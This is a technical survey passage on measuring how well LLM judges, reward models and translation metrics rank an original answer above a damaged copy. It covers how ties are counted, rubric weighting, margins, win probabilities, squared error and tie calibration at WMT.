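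A drawback of averaging log-odds is that criteria with equal weights no longer have equal influence. Mistral-7B's log-odds were on average 22 points higher when a response met a criterion than when it didn't, but this gap had a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria. A criterion whose gap is one standard deviation above average moves the score about two and a half times as much as one whose gap is one below. A random change on a criterion with a large gap can therefore hide the effect of damage to a criterion with a small one.

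Fan and colleagues saw this effect on ordinary pairs. The judge ordered 99.0% of pairs correctly when the uneven gaps favoured the better response, but only 86.4% when they favoured the worse one. Making all the gaps equal lowered the share of groups ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%, because stretching a small gap to full size also stretches the noise around it. Limiting extreme scores instead raised the share to 77.2%.

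### Equal answers and unsettled trade-offs

Two responses can have the same total because the judge gave them the same verdict on every criterion, or because each did better on different ones. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the second case with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A names two travel options and mentions the cost. Answer B recommends a single option and stays within 12 words. Each meets a different two of the four criteria, so they tie under equal weights. If A's two criteria have weights of 0.35 each and B's have 0.15 each, A wins by 0.70 to 0.30. Swapping the weights makes B win by the same margin.

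The tie doesn't mean the answers are equally good. The rubric doesn't specify how much brevity matters compared with a second option, so equal weighting treats them as equally important by default. Under Pan and colleagues' stricter rule, a response wins only if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.

A properly damaged copy is worse than the original on one criterion and equal on the rest, so the original wins under any positive weights. But if removing a fact also makes the answer shorter, and the rubric rewards brevity, then which answer is better depends on the weights.

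Random errors can also make a damaged pair look like a trade-off. In the ten-item example, the two versions have identical verdicts in about 56% of the ties, and in the other 44% each version is ahead on at least one criterion. A tester needs the separate verdicts to tell these cases apart, because the averages are equal in both.

LLM judges don't reliably leave trade-offs undecided. Pan and colleagues gave six judges, with reasoning turned off, the correct result on each of five criteria and told them to declare the comparison undetermined if each response was better on some criteria. All six gave the right answer whenever one response was clearly better or the two were equal, but they named a winner in 9 to 81% of the 1,345 trade-offs, depending on the judge. When a judge chose the same response in both display orders, it always chose the one ahead on more criteria, although the instructions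 forbade majority voting.

With reasoning turned on, three judges broke the rule only twice in 9,720 conflicts of this kind. But reasoning can't replace missing instructions for settling conflicts. When GPT-6.1-sol read the responses itself without such instructions, it named a winner in 176 of 400 cases, and in 119 of those it didn't state the trade-off it had made. So when a judge reads a rubric and gives one overall verdict, its tie rate partly reflects unstated weights.

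The verdicts on the criteria can matter more than the rule for combining them. Pan and colleagues applied their strict rule to human ratings of helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. The rule contradicted a person's overall choice in 0.6% of the pairs it decided when it used that person's own ratings, and in 28.8% of the same pairs when it used the average of three other people's ratings.

### Where to make the comparison

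There are three natural ways to compare an original with its damaged copy using a rubric. The tester can average the verdicts and compare the totals, compare the two versions on each criterion and take a vote, or look only at the criterion that the edit damaged. In the ten-item example, they give these results:

| Method | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, then compare | 71.6% | 24.7% | 3.7% |
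| Compare by criterion, then vote | 71.6% | 24.7% | 3.7% |
| Damaged criterion only | 80% | 20% | 0% |

Comparing averages tests the score that people will use to choose or train on responses, including the noise from other criteria. Comparing only the damaged criterion tests whether the judge noticed the damage where it should have. This requires a record of which criterion each edit was meant to affect. It also ignores mistakes on other criteria, so the tester should check separately that those verdicts didn't change. In the example, the judge notices the damage and gives both responses the same verdicts on the other nine criteria in only 56% of pairs.

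Voting checks whether the original beats its copy on more criteria than it loses. With equally weighted yes-or-no verdicts, this is the same as comparing averages, because the difference between the totals is the number of criteria won minus the number lost. The two methods can disagree when the verdicts are graded. Suppose an original gets 9, 7 and 7 on three criteria, and its copy gets 4, 8 and 8. The original has the higher average (7.7 against 6.7), but the copy wins the vote by two criteria to one. Voting ignores the size of each difference, so two small random rises outweigh one large drop. It also limits the effect of a single badly wrong score.

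Showing the judge both responses for each criterion can also change the results, because direct comparison can reveal differences that separate yes-or-no verdicts hide. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to train language models. For every prompt, the judge compares each pair of responses on each criterion. Each response gets a win rate for every criterion, with ties counted as half a win, and a formula combines the win rates into a reward.

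A model trained this way averaged 63.0 on four benchmarks. When Shen and colleagues used the same formula but had the judge score each response separately, the average was 57.9. This suggests that comparing responses directly on each criterion gives a better signal, but the evidence is indirect because the benchmarks measure the trained model, not the judge's accuracy. With eight responses and five criteria, direct comparison requires 140 comparisons per prompt, while scoring each response separately requires 40 verdicts. Asking about all the criteria in one request cuts the 140 comparisons to 28 requests, and the trained model still averaged 62.2.

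How the win rates are combined also matters. A weighted average alone gave 59.8. The full formula gives more weight to criteria on which the responses' results vary most and overlap least with the results on other criteria. It then gives higher scores to responses that are close to the best result on each criterion and far from the worst.

That formula suits a group of responses but can favor the wrong response in a single pair. Suppose response A wins on three criteria, response B wins on one, and all four are equally important. B's criterion overlaps least with the others, so it gets half the total weight. The formula gives B a reward of 0.63 and A 0.37. A tester using this idea for pairwise accuracy should keep the comparisons on each criterion and combine them with a plain or weighted vote.

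### How well rubric judges do on pairs

How ties are counted can change which test a rubric judge seems to do better on. Xie and colleagues trained a small classifier to estimate, from Qwen3-1.7B's internal state, the probability that a response meets a criterion. Its weighted scores had a pairwise accuracy of 92.4% on PointRubric and 88.8% on a set of science questions, with GPT-4o's labels as the reference. The PointRubric figure includes half credit for each of 287 exact ties, and there were no ties on the science questions.

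PointRubric's test set has 521 prompts with four responses each, which gives at most 3,126 pairs, so at least 9.2% of the pairs must have tied. Strict accuracy on PointRubric is therefore at most about 87.8%, which is below the result on the science questions.

The averages of probabilities tied surprisingly often, and Xie and colleagues don't explain why. Rounding may be the cause. Common 32-bit arithmetic stores a probability above about 0.99999997 as exactly 1, so two responses get identical scores if the classifier gives both a probability that high on every criterion. Or the scores may have come from yes-or-no verdicts rather than probabilities.

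Dhole and colleagues count ties as errors. When they had Qwen3-30B apply rubrics of 5 to 14 yes-or-no criteria, its accuracy was 52% on HealthBench, 76% on a test of argument quality and 62% on HelpSteer, a set of general preference data. GPT-5.5 compared the responses without a rubric and reached 64%, 90% and 79% on the same three tests. They also had language models turn the rubrics into small Python programs that score a response without a judge, and the best program reached 75% on HelpSteer.

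Dhole and colleagues don't report how often the rubric scores tied, which makes the 13-point gap on HelpSteer hard to interpret. If the judge tied on 26% of pairs and the program never did, half credit for ties would close the gap. The 52% on HealthBench may also be further above chance than it looks, because guessing gets less than 50% when some pairs tie.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) examined verdicts on single criteria from HealthBench. For each pair, a language model wrote one response meant to meet a criterion and another meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, changed its verdict correctly in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. This resembles a test on the damaged criterion alone, although the responses weren't edited copies of each other, and some may not have met or violated the criterion as intended.

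If a judge noticed damage that rarely in the ten-item example, and passed both versions whenever it missed the damage, half of all pairs would tie, and its accuracy would be 41% under strict scoring and 66% with half credit for ties. Its accuracy on decided pairs would still be 82%, so a report that left out ties could make this judge look fairly good.

Bagaria and colleagues also kept the response fixed and reversed the criterion. The verdict flipped as intended in 16.8% of cases for responses by Gemma and 32.2% for responses by Llama. Some of the failures to flip may not be judge errors, because a response can fail both a criterion and its reverse. For example, an answer that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin". The judge is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about current large judges.

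## Is a strictly higher score the right requirement?

Strict accuracy gives a scorer credit for a pair only if it scores the original higher than the damaged copy. The size of the difference doesn't count, though, and scorers that never tie have an advantage. Strict accuracy also can't distinguish a scorer that detects damage from one that gives every edited text a lower score.

### The case for strictness

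If the tester knows that an edit made an answer worse, equal scores mean the damage didn't affect the result. A judge that gives every answer a 7 can't detect damage, yet it gets 50% if ties earn half credit. Strict accuracy gives it 0%.

The rule also works without a threshold. It depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the result. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that a measure of reward models for best-of-N selection should have this property, because rescaling the scores doesn't change which answer wins. They add that if a reward model learns only from comparisons, there may be no true numerical reward for its scores to match, only a true order. However, when a pair has a true winner, their own measure counts a tie by the reward model as half an error, not a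 full error as the strict rule does. On damaged copies, it therefore equals 1 minus half-credit accuracy.

### Does a lead of 0.001 deserve full credit?

Pairwise accuracy gives a lead of 0.001 the same credit as a lead of 3. On a single pair, the small lead could easily be an accident. But over many pairs, accidental leads would go to the damaged copy about half the time, so a scorer can't reach 95% on meaningless leads. A tester can also check the close pairs separately. If the scorer orders 90% of them correctly, its small leads carry information.

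The objection is harder to answer when some damage matters much more than other damage, because a spelling mistake and a fatal dose each count as one pair. DiIanni and Deutsch (2025), in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, raise this problem for machine translation, where people mark each error as minor or major. Their measure is the correlation between the difference in the scorer's scores for two translations of the same sentence and the difference in people's scores for them.

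DiIanni and Deutsch compared their measure with three-way accuracy, which checks only whether the scorer gives the right relation (higher, lower or equal). One of the 26 scorers had only the translation, not the source sentence, so it could judge fluency but couldn't check the meaning. It ranked sixth on three-way accuracy and sixteenth on the new measure. DiIanni and Deutsch also built a perfect detector for each type of error. A detector's result depended mostly on how heavily people penalise that error under the new measure, but mostly on how common the error is under three-way accuracy.

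With damaged copies, the tester often knows which answer is worse but not by how much. If the tester sets every true difference to 1, the correlation becomes

average lead / √(average squared lead).

For the ten-pair example, with leads of 3, 1, 5, 0, −2, 1, 3, 0, −1 and 4, this is 1.4/√6.6 = 0.54. If the lead of 5 had been 50, the result would fall to 0.37, even though the only change is a larger lead on a pair the judge already ranked correctly. DiIanni and Deutsch acknowledge that a single extreme score can distort their measure, and suggest limiting such scores.

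### Requiring a minimum lead

Another way to deal with tiny leads is to count a pair as correct only if

s(x, y⁺) − s(x, y⁻) > m.

Strict accuracy is the case where the required margin m is 0. Choosing m is difficult because a one-point lead means different things for different scorers. A developer could also get every correctly ordered pair past any fixed margin by multiplying all the scores by a large enough number.

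Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, estimated how often people prefer the translation system that scores higher on an automatic metric, depending on the size of its lead. For each of ten metrics, they grouped 6,530 pairs of systems that people had also evaluated by the difference in metric score. The table compares BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a human translation, and CometKiwi, a trained model that needs no human translation.

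| Estimated agreement with people | BLEU lead | CometKiwi lead | BLEU lead / CometKiwi lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.52 | 0.08 | 6.5 |
| 65% | 1.06 | 0.24 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 1.79 | 0.42 | 4.3 |
| 85% | 3.35 | 0.67 | 5.0 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.85 | |

Multiplying by a constant can't align the two metrics, because the number in the last column varies from row to row. No BLEU lead is as trustworthy as a CometKiwi lead of 0.85. The table covers average scores over whole test sets, so its numbers don't apply to single answers, but the same score gap can also mean different things for different reward models. How often people agree with a metric at a given lead also depends on the data. When Kocmi and colleagues applied their thresholds to another collection of translations, one metric agreed with people much less often than predicted.

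A tester who wants a margin therefore has to set it separately for each scorer, for instance at the lead where the scorer is right 80% of the time on other labelled pairs. (Tie calibration, from Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, sets a similar threshold to decide which differences count as ties.)

The margin can also be based on the scorer's own scores. In RewardBench 2's section of prompts with several correct answers, part of the result depends on whether the score gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the highest- and lowest-scored correct answers. Malik and colleagues want the signal for correctness to be stronger than any preference among correct answers.

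The same idea works for damaged copies if we require the original to lead the damaged copy by more than the good versions differ from each other. Suppose an original scores 6.2, two faithful paraphrases score 5.9 and 6.3, and the damaged copy scores 6.0. The original leads the damaged copy by 0.2, but the three good versions differ by up to 0.4, so the pair passes the strict test and fails this one. Multiplying all four scores by ten changes neither result.

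### Scoring the same pair many times

If a scorer's output varies from run to run, the tester can measure how often the original wins. Write S⁺ and S⁻ for the scores that the better and worse responses get on a random run. The win probability, with half credit for ties, is

p = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½P(S⁺ = S⁻).

In the earlier example of a judge with a ten-point scale, the better response scored higher on 53% of draws and tied on 33.5%, so p is about 70%. The most likely score was 8 for both responses, so strict accuracy would have recorded only a tie.

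Wang and colleagues calculate almost the same quantity from token probabilities, without repeated runs. Their "probability of superiority" is the chance of a win minus the chance of a loss, which equals 2p − 1. It picked the winner no more accurately than comparing mean scores did. With GPT-4o on RewardBench, it reached 87.8% accuracy, against 88.0% for the mean and 84.0% for the most likely score. Unlike a comparison of means, it also measures how consistent the preference is. In *IRPM*, the judge also scores each response eight times, but the tester compares the two averages. This removes many ties but still yields a single verdict for each pair.

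Scoring the same texts repeatedly shows whether a small lead recurs or appeared by chance. It adds no information if a reward model gives a text the same score every time. For such a model, the win probability p can only be 0, ½ or 1, and even a lead of 0.001 makes it 1.

Win probabilities can also form a cycle when there are more than two answers. Suppose answer A is equally likely to score 2, 4 or 9, answer B 1, 6 or 8, and answer C 3, 5 or 7. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 5/9, though all three have a mean score of 5. Cycles make win probability an awkward way to pick the best of several answers, but they can't occur with a single damaged pair.

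### How random noise raises strict accuracy

A developer can raise strict accuracy to the half-credit value, without improving the scorer's judgment, by adding the tiny random numbers described earlier. Suppose g is the smallest non-zero difference between the two scores in any test pair, and the developer adds an independent random number between −g/2 and g/2 to every score. If the better response gets e⁺ and the worse one e⁻, their difference changes from d to

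d′ = d + (e⁺ − e⁻).

The added term is always smaller than g in size. If d isn't zero, d′ therefore has the same sign as d, so every win stays a win and every loss stays a loss. If d is zero, the response with the larger random number wins, and each response has the same chance of getting it. On average, half of the T ties become wins and half become losses, so

expected strict accuracy after noise = (W + T/2)/N.

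Half-credit accuracy keeps the same expected value, because each tie was worth half a point and is now worth a full point half the time.

In IsoVRBench, the noise would move VisionReward from seventh place to about third if no other model used the trick.

*Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* (2024) describes an experiment of this kind with two translation metrics that use a limited set of scores. The researchers made a copy of each metric and added noise too small to reverse the order of two different scores. They reasoned that a fair test should rank the noisy copies no higher than the originals. But if the data excludes pairs that people rated equal, their measure is the same as strict accuracy, and the noisy copy of the metric GEMBA-MQM would rank second while GEMBA-MQM itself would rank second to last.

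Testers who use strict accuracy can detect such noise by scoring the same text twice, but only if the noise is new each time. A developer could calculate the noise from the text itself, so that identical texts always get identical scores. The last digits of a reward model's score may act in much the same way without anyone intending it.

Breaking ties at random adds, on average, half of a scorer's tie rate to its accuracy. If one scorer leads another by more than half of the other's tie rate, random tie-breaking can't explain the lead. In IsoVRBench, PickScore leads VisionReward by 11.7 points, which is only slightly more than half of VisionReward's tie rate (10.6 points).

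### Fine scales and coarse scales

Strict accuracy favours fine scales even when nobody cheats. Suppose two scorers both detect the damage in 70% of pairs and can't tell the answers apart in the other 30%. One uses whole numbers and ties on those 30%, so its strict accuracy is 70%. The other gives scores with many decimal places, so its ordering of those pairs is effectively random. It gets half of them right, which raises its strict accuracy to 85%. If ties get half credit, both scorers get 85%.

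The scorers in IsoVRBench differ greatly in how often they tie. Li and colleagues counted about 15,000 distinct scores each from PickScore and VideoReward, which rarely tie. LiFT produced only ten distinct scores and gave 40% of clips a 0.9. Two scores drawn independently from LiFT's distribution would match 25.8% of the time, but its actual tie rate was 61.3% because the two clips in a pair share a prompt and most of their content.

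One can defend the penalty for coarse scales on practical grounds. If a product shows users only whole-number scores, they will miss any damage that doesn't change the whole number, whatever the reason for the tie.

The penalty makes less sense as a measure of the underlying judge, because testers can often get a finer score from the same model. Li and colleagues had two general models rate videos from 0 to 9. When they used the digit each model wrote, Qwen3-VL-8B tied on 47 to 54% of sampled pairs and GPT-4.1 on 17 to 20%. When they averaged the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, both tied on less than 1%. When they asked Qwen for a score with two decimals, it used only nine different values and still tied on 54% of pairs. Strict accuracy therefore tests the judge together with the method of reading its score, so comparisons should use the same method for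 every judge where possible.

### Giving credit for justified confidence

Strict accuracy gives a scorer no reason to admit uncertainty, since a tie earns nothing and a guess may earn a point. Squared error does give it one. The scorer states a probability p that the original is better, and the penalty for the pair is

(1 − p)².

The average penalty is called the Brier score, and lower is better. The penalty is 0 for a confident correct verdict, 0.25 for a tie (p = ½) and 1 for a confident wrong verdict.

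Suppose a scorer has a chance q of picking the better answer in pairs of a certain kind. If it gives its pick a probability p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is smallest when p = q. With q = 0.7, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average, a tie costs 0.25 and claiming certainty costs 0.30. As Wang and colleagues point out, accuracy favours naming a winner whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. Under squared error, a claim of certainty beats a tie only above 75%.

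The mean score was higher for the right answer in 72 to 73% of GPT-4o's ties, so using it to break ties raises accuracy. But treating those verdicts as certain would increase the squared error. Breaking ties with random noise would increase it even more, to 0.5 per pair, if those verdicts were also treated as certain.

The drawback is that the scorer has to supply probabilities. The Bradley-Terry formula turns a reward model's lead of 0.5 into a probability of 62%, but if the developer multiplies all scores by ten, the lead becomes 5 and the probability 99.3%. This changes the penalty even though the order of the answers stays the same. Sriraman and Block object to squared error on raw rewards for the same reason. Before applying the penalty to preferences, a tester should fit each scorer's scale on separate labelled pairs.

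### When every edit lowers the score

A judge that marks down any unfamiliar phrasing can do well on damaged copies. Adding more damaged copies wouldn't reveal the problem. If the drops in score are large and consistent, a minimum lead, repeated scoring or squared error wouldn't reveal it either.

The tester also needs harmless edits. Under a joint requirement, a scorer passes an item only if it scores the damaged copy lower than the original and a faithful paraphrase the same as the original. In this invented example, two judges each score 100 originals, 100 damaged copies and 100 paraphrases.

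| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged copy scores lower (strict accuracy) | 90% | 80% |
| Paraphrase gets a different score | 40% | 5% |
| Items that pass both tests | 50–60% | 75–80% |

Judge A has the higher strict accuracy, but Judge B scores higher on the joint requirement no matter how the errors overlap. The last row is a range because the result depends on how many items have both kinds of error. Judge A misses the damage in 10 items and changes the paraphrase's score in 40, so 50 items pass if these are all different items, and 60 pass if the 10 are among the 40.

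The lower end of the range is the detection rate minus the rate of changes after harmless edits. A scorer that marks down every edit gets 100% − 100% = 0, and a judge that gives everything a 7 gets 0% − 0% = 0.

Subtracting the two rates also reverses the order of two real judges in the MT-Bench results from MAWILE. The table shows percentages.

| Edits written by | Judge | Damage detected | Changed by harmless edit | Difference |
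|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 65.4 | 11.7 | 53.7 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.9 | 6.0 | 56.9 |
| Kimi K3 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.9 | 12.2 | 56.7 |
| Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 65.4 | 5.7 | 59.7 |

DeepSeek detects more damage in both runs, but GPT-5.6 Luna has the larger difference. The comparison is rough, because Hassell and colleagues designed the two rates to be read separately. Some of their harmless edits change the judge's instructions or rubric and leave the answer unchanged. In the run with the Kimi K3 edits, reordering the rubric's criteria had the largest effect on DeepSeek, changing 15.9% of its verdicts and lowering one answer's average score from 9.5 to 2.0. This is a serious weakness in a judge, but it isn't a reaction to edited answers. A combined figure can also hide a complete failure on one type of damage. In the same run, DeepSeek detected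 none of the errors that broke a required format.

### Stability without a tolerance

Requiring a paraphrase to keep exactly the same score is reasonable for a judge that uses whole numbers. A reward model changes its score after almost any rewording, so it would fail nearly every item. In this form the joint requirement favours coarse scales, which is the opposite of the bias in strict accuracy. Allowing small changes fixes this, but the tester then has to choose a tolerance for each scorer because, as with a minimum lead, scorers use different units.

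Whether a result counts as "unchanged" can also depend on what the tester measures. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026), eight models listed the morally relevant features of short scenarios. Irrelevant changes to the text often altered how many features a model listed, but the lists stayed similar in meaning.

One way to avoid a tolerance is to compare the damaged copy with the paraphrase as well as with the original:

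s(x, damaged copy) < s(x, original)

s(x, damaged copy) < s(x, paraphrase).

A scorer that takes off the same amount for any edit scores the original above the damaged copy but gives the paraphrase and the damaged copy the same score. If it takes off a random amount, it scores the paraphrase above the damaged copy only half the time. A reward model can pass even if it scores the paraphrase a little differently from the original. Random scores for all three versions would put the damaged copy last 33% of the time, which is the chance rate. Malik and colleagues apply a similar rule in RewardBench 2 when they check whether every correct answer to a prompt scores above every incorrect one.

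The two edits should be similar in size and come from the same editor. If the paraphrase rewrites the whole answer and the damaging edit changes a single digit, a scorer that penalises rewriting will score the paraphrase lowest even if it detects the wrong digit.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Requiring a strictly higher score makes sense for detecting damage, provided the tester also includes harmless edits. Giving half credit for ties is better for comparing how well scorers choose between answers. Measuring how strongly a scorer prefers one answer requires more than the order of the scores.

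| Criterion | Purpose | What the tester needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict accuracy | detecting damage in the scores as users see them | damaged pairs |
| Half-credit accuracy | choosing between two answers | damaged pairs |
| Minimum lead | detecting damage by a clear margin | a margin set for each scorer |
| Joint requirement | detecting damage and not just change | damaged copies and harmless edits |
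| Win probability over repeated scorings | measuring how consistently the scorer prefers one answer | repeated runs or token probabilities |
| Squared error | measuring whether the strength of a preference is justified | probabilities on a fitted scale |

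## What if the two answers are equally good?

The measures so far assume that one answer in every pair is better. But "red" and "green" are equally good answers to "Name a color of the rainbow", and so are an answer and its faithful paraphrase. A scorer should give both answers in such a pair the same score. Strict accuracy can't credit this tie, because neither order is correct. Lenient accuracy credits it, but also credits ties on pairs where one answer is clearly better.

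If a tester leaves out the equal pairs, a scorer that would correctly tie on them gets the same result as one that always picks a winner.

### Ties between translations

Ties are common in machine translation research. WMT, an annual conference, runs a competition for automatic scorers, which the field calls metrics. Expert translators mark the errors in each translation, and the penalties for those errors add up to a score, so two translations without errors get equal scores. In the 2022 data, 13 to 15 systems had translated the same sentences. Deutsch and colleagues compared translations of the same sentence from English into German and found that the experts' scores tied on 53% of pairs. In three quarters of those ties, neither translation had an error. The tie rate was 42% from Chinese into English and 44% from English into Russian, and they expect more ties as translation systems improve.

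The metrics differ even more in how often they tie. Metric-X and COMET-22, two trained models with decimal scores, tied on about 1% of the English-German pairs. MaTESe, which finds errors and adds up penalties for them, tied on 72%. GEMBA-GPT-4, an LLM judge, tied on 70%.

### Three-way accuracy and Kendall's tau

When both the experts and the scorer can tie, a pair has five possible outcomes:

- W: both put the same translation first
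- L: they put different translations first
- T_b: both tie
- T_s: only the scorer ties
- T_e: only the experts tie

With N as the total, the share of pairs on which the scorer gives the right relation is

three-way accuracy = (W + T_b)/N.

Deutsch and colleagues proposed this measure, which they call acc_eq, to replace Kendall's τ (tau), a rank correlation from 1938. The basic version of τ is (W − L)/N, which ranges from −1, when the scorer reverses every pair, to 1, when it orders every pair correctly. WMT has used several variants that treat ties differently.

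Their example has six translations, and higher scores are better.

| Translation | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Metric 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Metric 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Six translations make 15 pairs, and the experts rate the two translations equal in six of them. Metric 1 ties the same six pairs, orders eight of the other nine correctly, and reverses E and F. Metric 2 orders all nine correctly but scores one translation higher in each of the six tied pairs. Metric 1 is therefore right on 14 pairs and Metric 2 on nine.

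| Measure | Years at WMT | Formula | Metric 1 | Metric 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ_a | none | (W − L)/N | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| τ_b | 2021–2022 | (W − L)/√((W + L + T_e)(W + L + T_s)) | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| τ₁₀ | 2010–2012, 2017–2020 | (W − L − T_s)/(W + L + T_s) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τ₁₃ | 2013 | (W − L)/(W + L) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| τ₁₄ | 2014–2016 | (W − L)/(W + L + T_s) | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Three-way accuracy | | (W + T_b)/N | 0.93 | 0.60 |

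No variant of τ scores Metric 1 clearly higher than Metric 2. Three of them give Metric 2 a 1.00, the same score they would give a metric that copied the experts' scores exactly.

Those three (τ₁₀, τ₁₃ and τ₁₄) ignore every pair on which the experts tie. On the remaining pairs they are familiar measures on a scale from −1 to 1:

τ₁₀ = 2 × strict accuracy − 1

τ₁₃ = 2 × decided-pair accuracy − 1

τ₁₄ = 2 × half-credit accuracy − 1.

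Between 2010 and 2020, WMT in effect counted a metric's ties as errors, then left them out, then gave them half credit, and then counted them as errors again.

### How hard sentences drop out of the average

WMT usually computed τ separately for each source sentence and then averaged the results. If a metric gives every translation of a sentence the same score, W and L are both zero, so τ_b is zero divided by zero. In practice, the sentence drops out of the average.

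Suppose a metric has a τ_b of 0.6 on an easy sentence and −0.2 on a hard one, for an average of 0.2. If the developer rounds the scores so coarsely that all translations of the hard sentence tie, only the easy sentence counts and the average can rise to 0.6. Deutsch and colleagues tried this with Metric-X by sorting its scores into a few equal-width groups. The average correlation became much higher, but it was calculated from fewer sentences.

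The problem also affected the published ranking, though there was no sign of cheating. MaTESe ranked above Metric-X on English-German, with a τ_b of 0.281 compared to 0.270, but MaTESe's average covered 773 sentences and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On those 773 sentences, Metric-X scored 0.296.

Counting an undefined correlation as zero would close this loophole, but it would penalise a metric for giving equal scores to translations that the experts also consider equal. Three-way accuracy is always defined, so it can include every sentence.

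### When does random tie-breaking help?

Breaking ties at random raises τ₁₀, just as it raises strict accuracy. Deutsch and colleagues estimate that it would raise MaTESe from −0.459 and GEMBA-GPT-3.5 from −0.344, both to about 0.15. COMET-22, which rarely ties, would gain only about 0.005. MaTESe's gain implies that it tied on roughly 61% of the pairs that the experts had ordered.

Three-way accuracy makes this trick riskier, because breaking a tie at random loses the credit if the experts tied too. Deutsch and colleagues conclude that the measure has no systematic bias for or against ties. Whether the trick works depends on the data, though. Let q be the share of a scorer's ties on which the experts also tie. Keeping the ties gets a share q of these pairs right, while breaking them at random gets (1 − q)/2 right. Breaking them is better whenever

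(1 − q)/2 > q, or q < 1/3.

If experts tie on 53% of pairs, a scorer will usually get higher accuracy by keeping its ties. In WMT's 2021 data for Chinese to English, experts tied on only 23% of pairs. A scorer whose ties were unrelated to the experts' ties would have q = 23% and would get higher accuracy by breaking its ties.

### Tie calibration, step by step

Three-way accuracy has the opposite problem with scorers that almost never tie, such as Metric-X. They get nearly every equal pair wrong, even if they give the two translations almost the same score. Tie calibration solves this by treating small differences as ties:

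1. For every pair, compute the difference between the scorer's two scores. Each difference is a candidate for the threshold ε (epsilon).
2. For each candidate, treat all pairs whose scores differ by no more than ε as ties.
3. Compute the three-way accuracy that results.
4. Keep the threshold with the highest accuracy.

With many translations there are a great many candidates, so Deutsch and colleagues used a sample of pairs to speed up the search.

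In the six-translation example, calibration does this to Metric 2:

| Threshold ε | Equal pairs right (of 6) | Unequal pairs right (of 9) | Three-way accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 | 60% |
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 67% |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 67% |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 47% |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 40% |

Raising the threshold gets more of the equal pairs right but some of the unequal ones wrong. Metric 2 can't get above 67% at any threshold, because its scores for A and D, which are equally good, differ by more than its scores for E and F, which aren't.

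A third, invented metric gives the six translations 0.00, 0.02, 0.05, 0.01, 1.10 and 1.90. Without calibration it also gets 60%, because it never gives two translations the same score. With a threshold of 0.05 it gets all 15 pairs right. Calibration can therefore distinguish a metric that gives equally good translations nearly equal scores from one that spreads their scores out.

### Calibrated results at WMT 2022

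The table shows some of the results for English to German. The ranks are out of 18 metrics, including an artificial one that ties on every pair.

| Metric | τ_b (rank) | τ₁₀ (rank) | Calibrated three-way accuracy (rank) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric-X | 0.270 (4) | 0.381 (1) | 60.5% (1) | 0.04 |
| COMET-22 | 0.258 (5) | 0.366 (2) | 59.4% (3) | 0.11 |
| MaTESe | 0.281 (2) | −0.459 (16) | 58.2% (4) | 0 |
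| GEMBA-GPT-4 | 0.322 (1) | −0.367 (15) | 57.3% (6) | 4 |
| GEMBA-GPT-3.5 | 0.209 (8) | −0.344 (14) | 54.5% (15) | 15 |
| Always ties | 0.000 (17) | −1.000 (18) | 53.4% (18) | 0 |

GEMBA-GPT-4 is first under τ_b, fifteenth under τ₁₀ and sixth under calibrated three-way accuracy. Metrics that seldom tie move much less.

A metric that calls every pair a tie scores 53.4%, 7.1 points below the best metric. No metric can score lower than that after calibration, because a large enough threshold turns every pair into a tie. A calibrated accuracy of 55% on this data is therefore barely above what a metric gets without using any information about the answers, though the same figure would mean something different on data with few ties.

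To see what lies behind a three-way accuracy, a tester can compute precision and recall separately for ties and for orderings.

| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | T_b/(T_b + T_s) | T_b/(T_b + T_e) |
| Orderings | W/(W + L + T_e) | W/(W + L + T_s) |

A scorer that calls every pair a tie has perfect recall for ties and zero recall for orderings. Deutsch and colleagues measured F₁, which combines precision and recall, and found that COMET-22 identified ties better than it ordered unequal pairs at almost every threshold. A user who mostly cares about correct orderings could choose a threshold for that purpose instead of the one that maximises three-way accuracy.

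### Where the threshold can mislead

Calibration chooses the threshold on the same data used to rank the scorers. To test how well a threshold works on other data, Deutsch and colleagues chose one for the metric BLEURT-20 on the 2021 data and applied it to the 2022 data, and vice versa. For English to German, the two thresholds differed by 0.03 and the accuracy changed by about 2% of its value. For Chinese to English, the thresholds didn't transfer well, probably because the experts' scores tied on 23% of pairs in 2021 and 41% in 2022.

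The one-third rule helps explain this. If two scores are so close that their order is no better than a coin toss, calling them a tie raises accuracy only when the experts tie on more than a third of such pairs. Experts seldom tied that often in the 2021 data, and the best threshold was close to zero. Deutsch and colleagues consider it fair to fit the threshold on the test data because every metric gets its own best threshold. But the resulting accuracy assumes an ideal threshold, so someone who has to set one in advance should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

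Ties made with a threshold can also be inconsistent. If three translations score 1, 2 and 3 and the threshold is 1, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first. This does no harm when each pair counts separately, but the ties can't be turned into a ranking.

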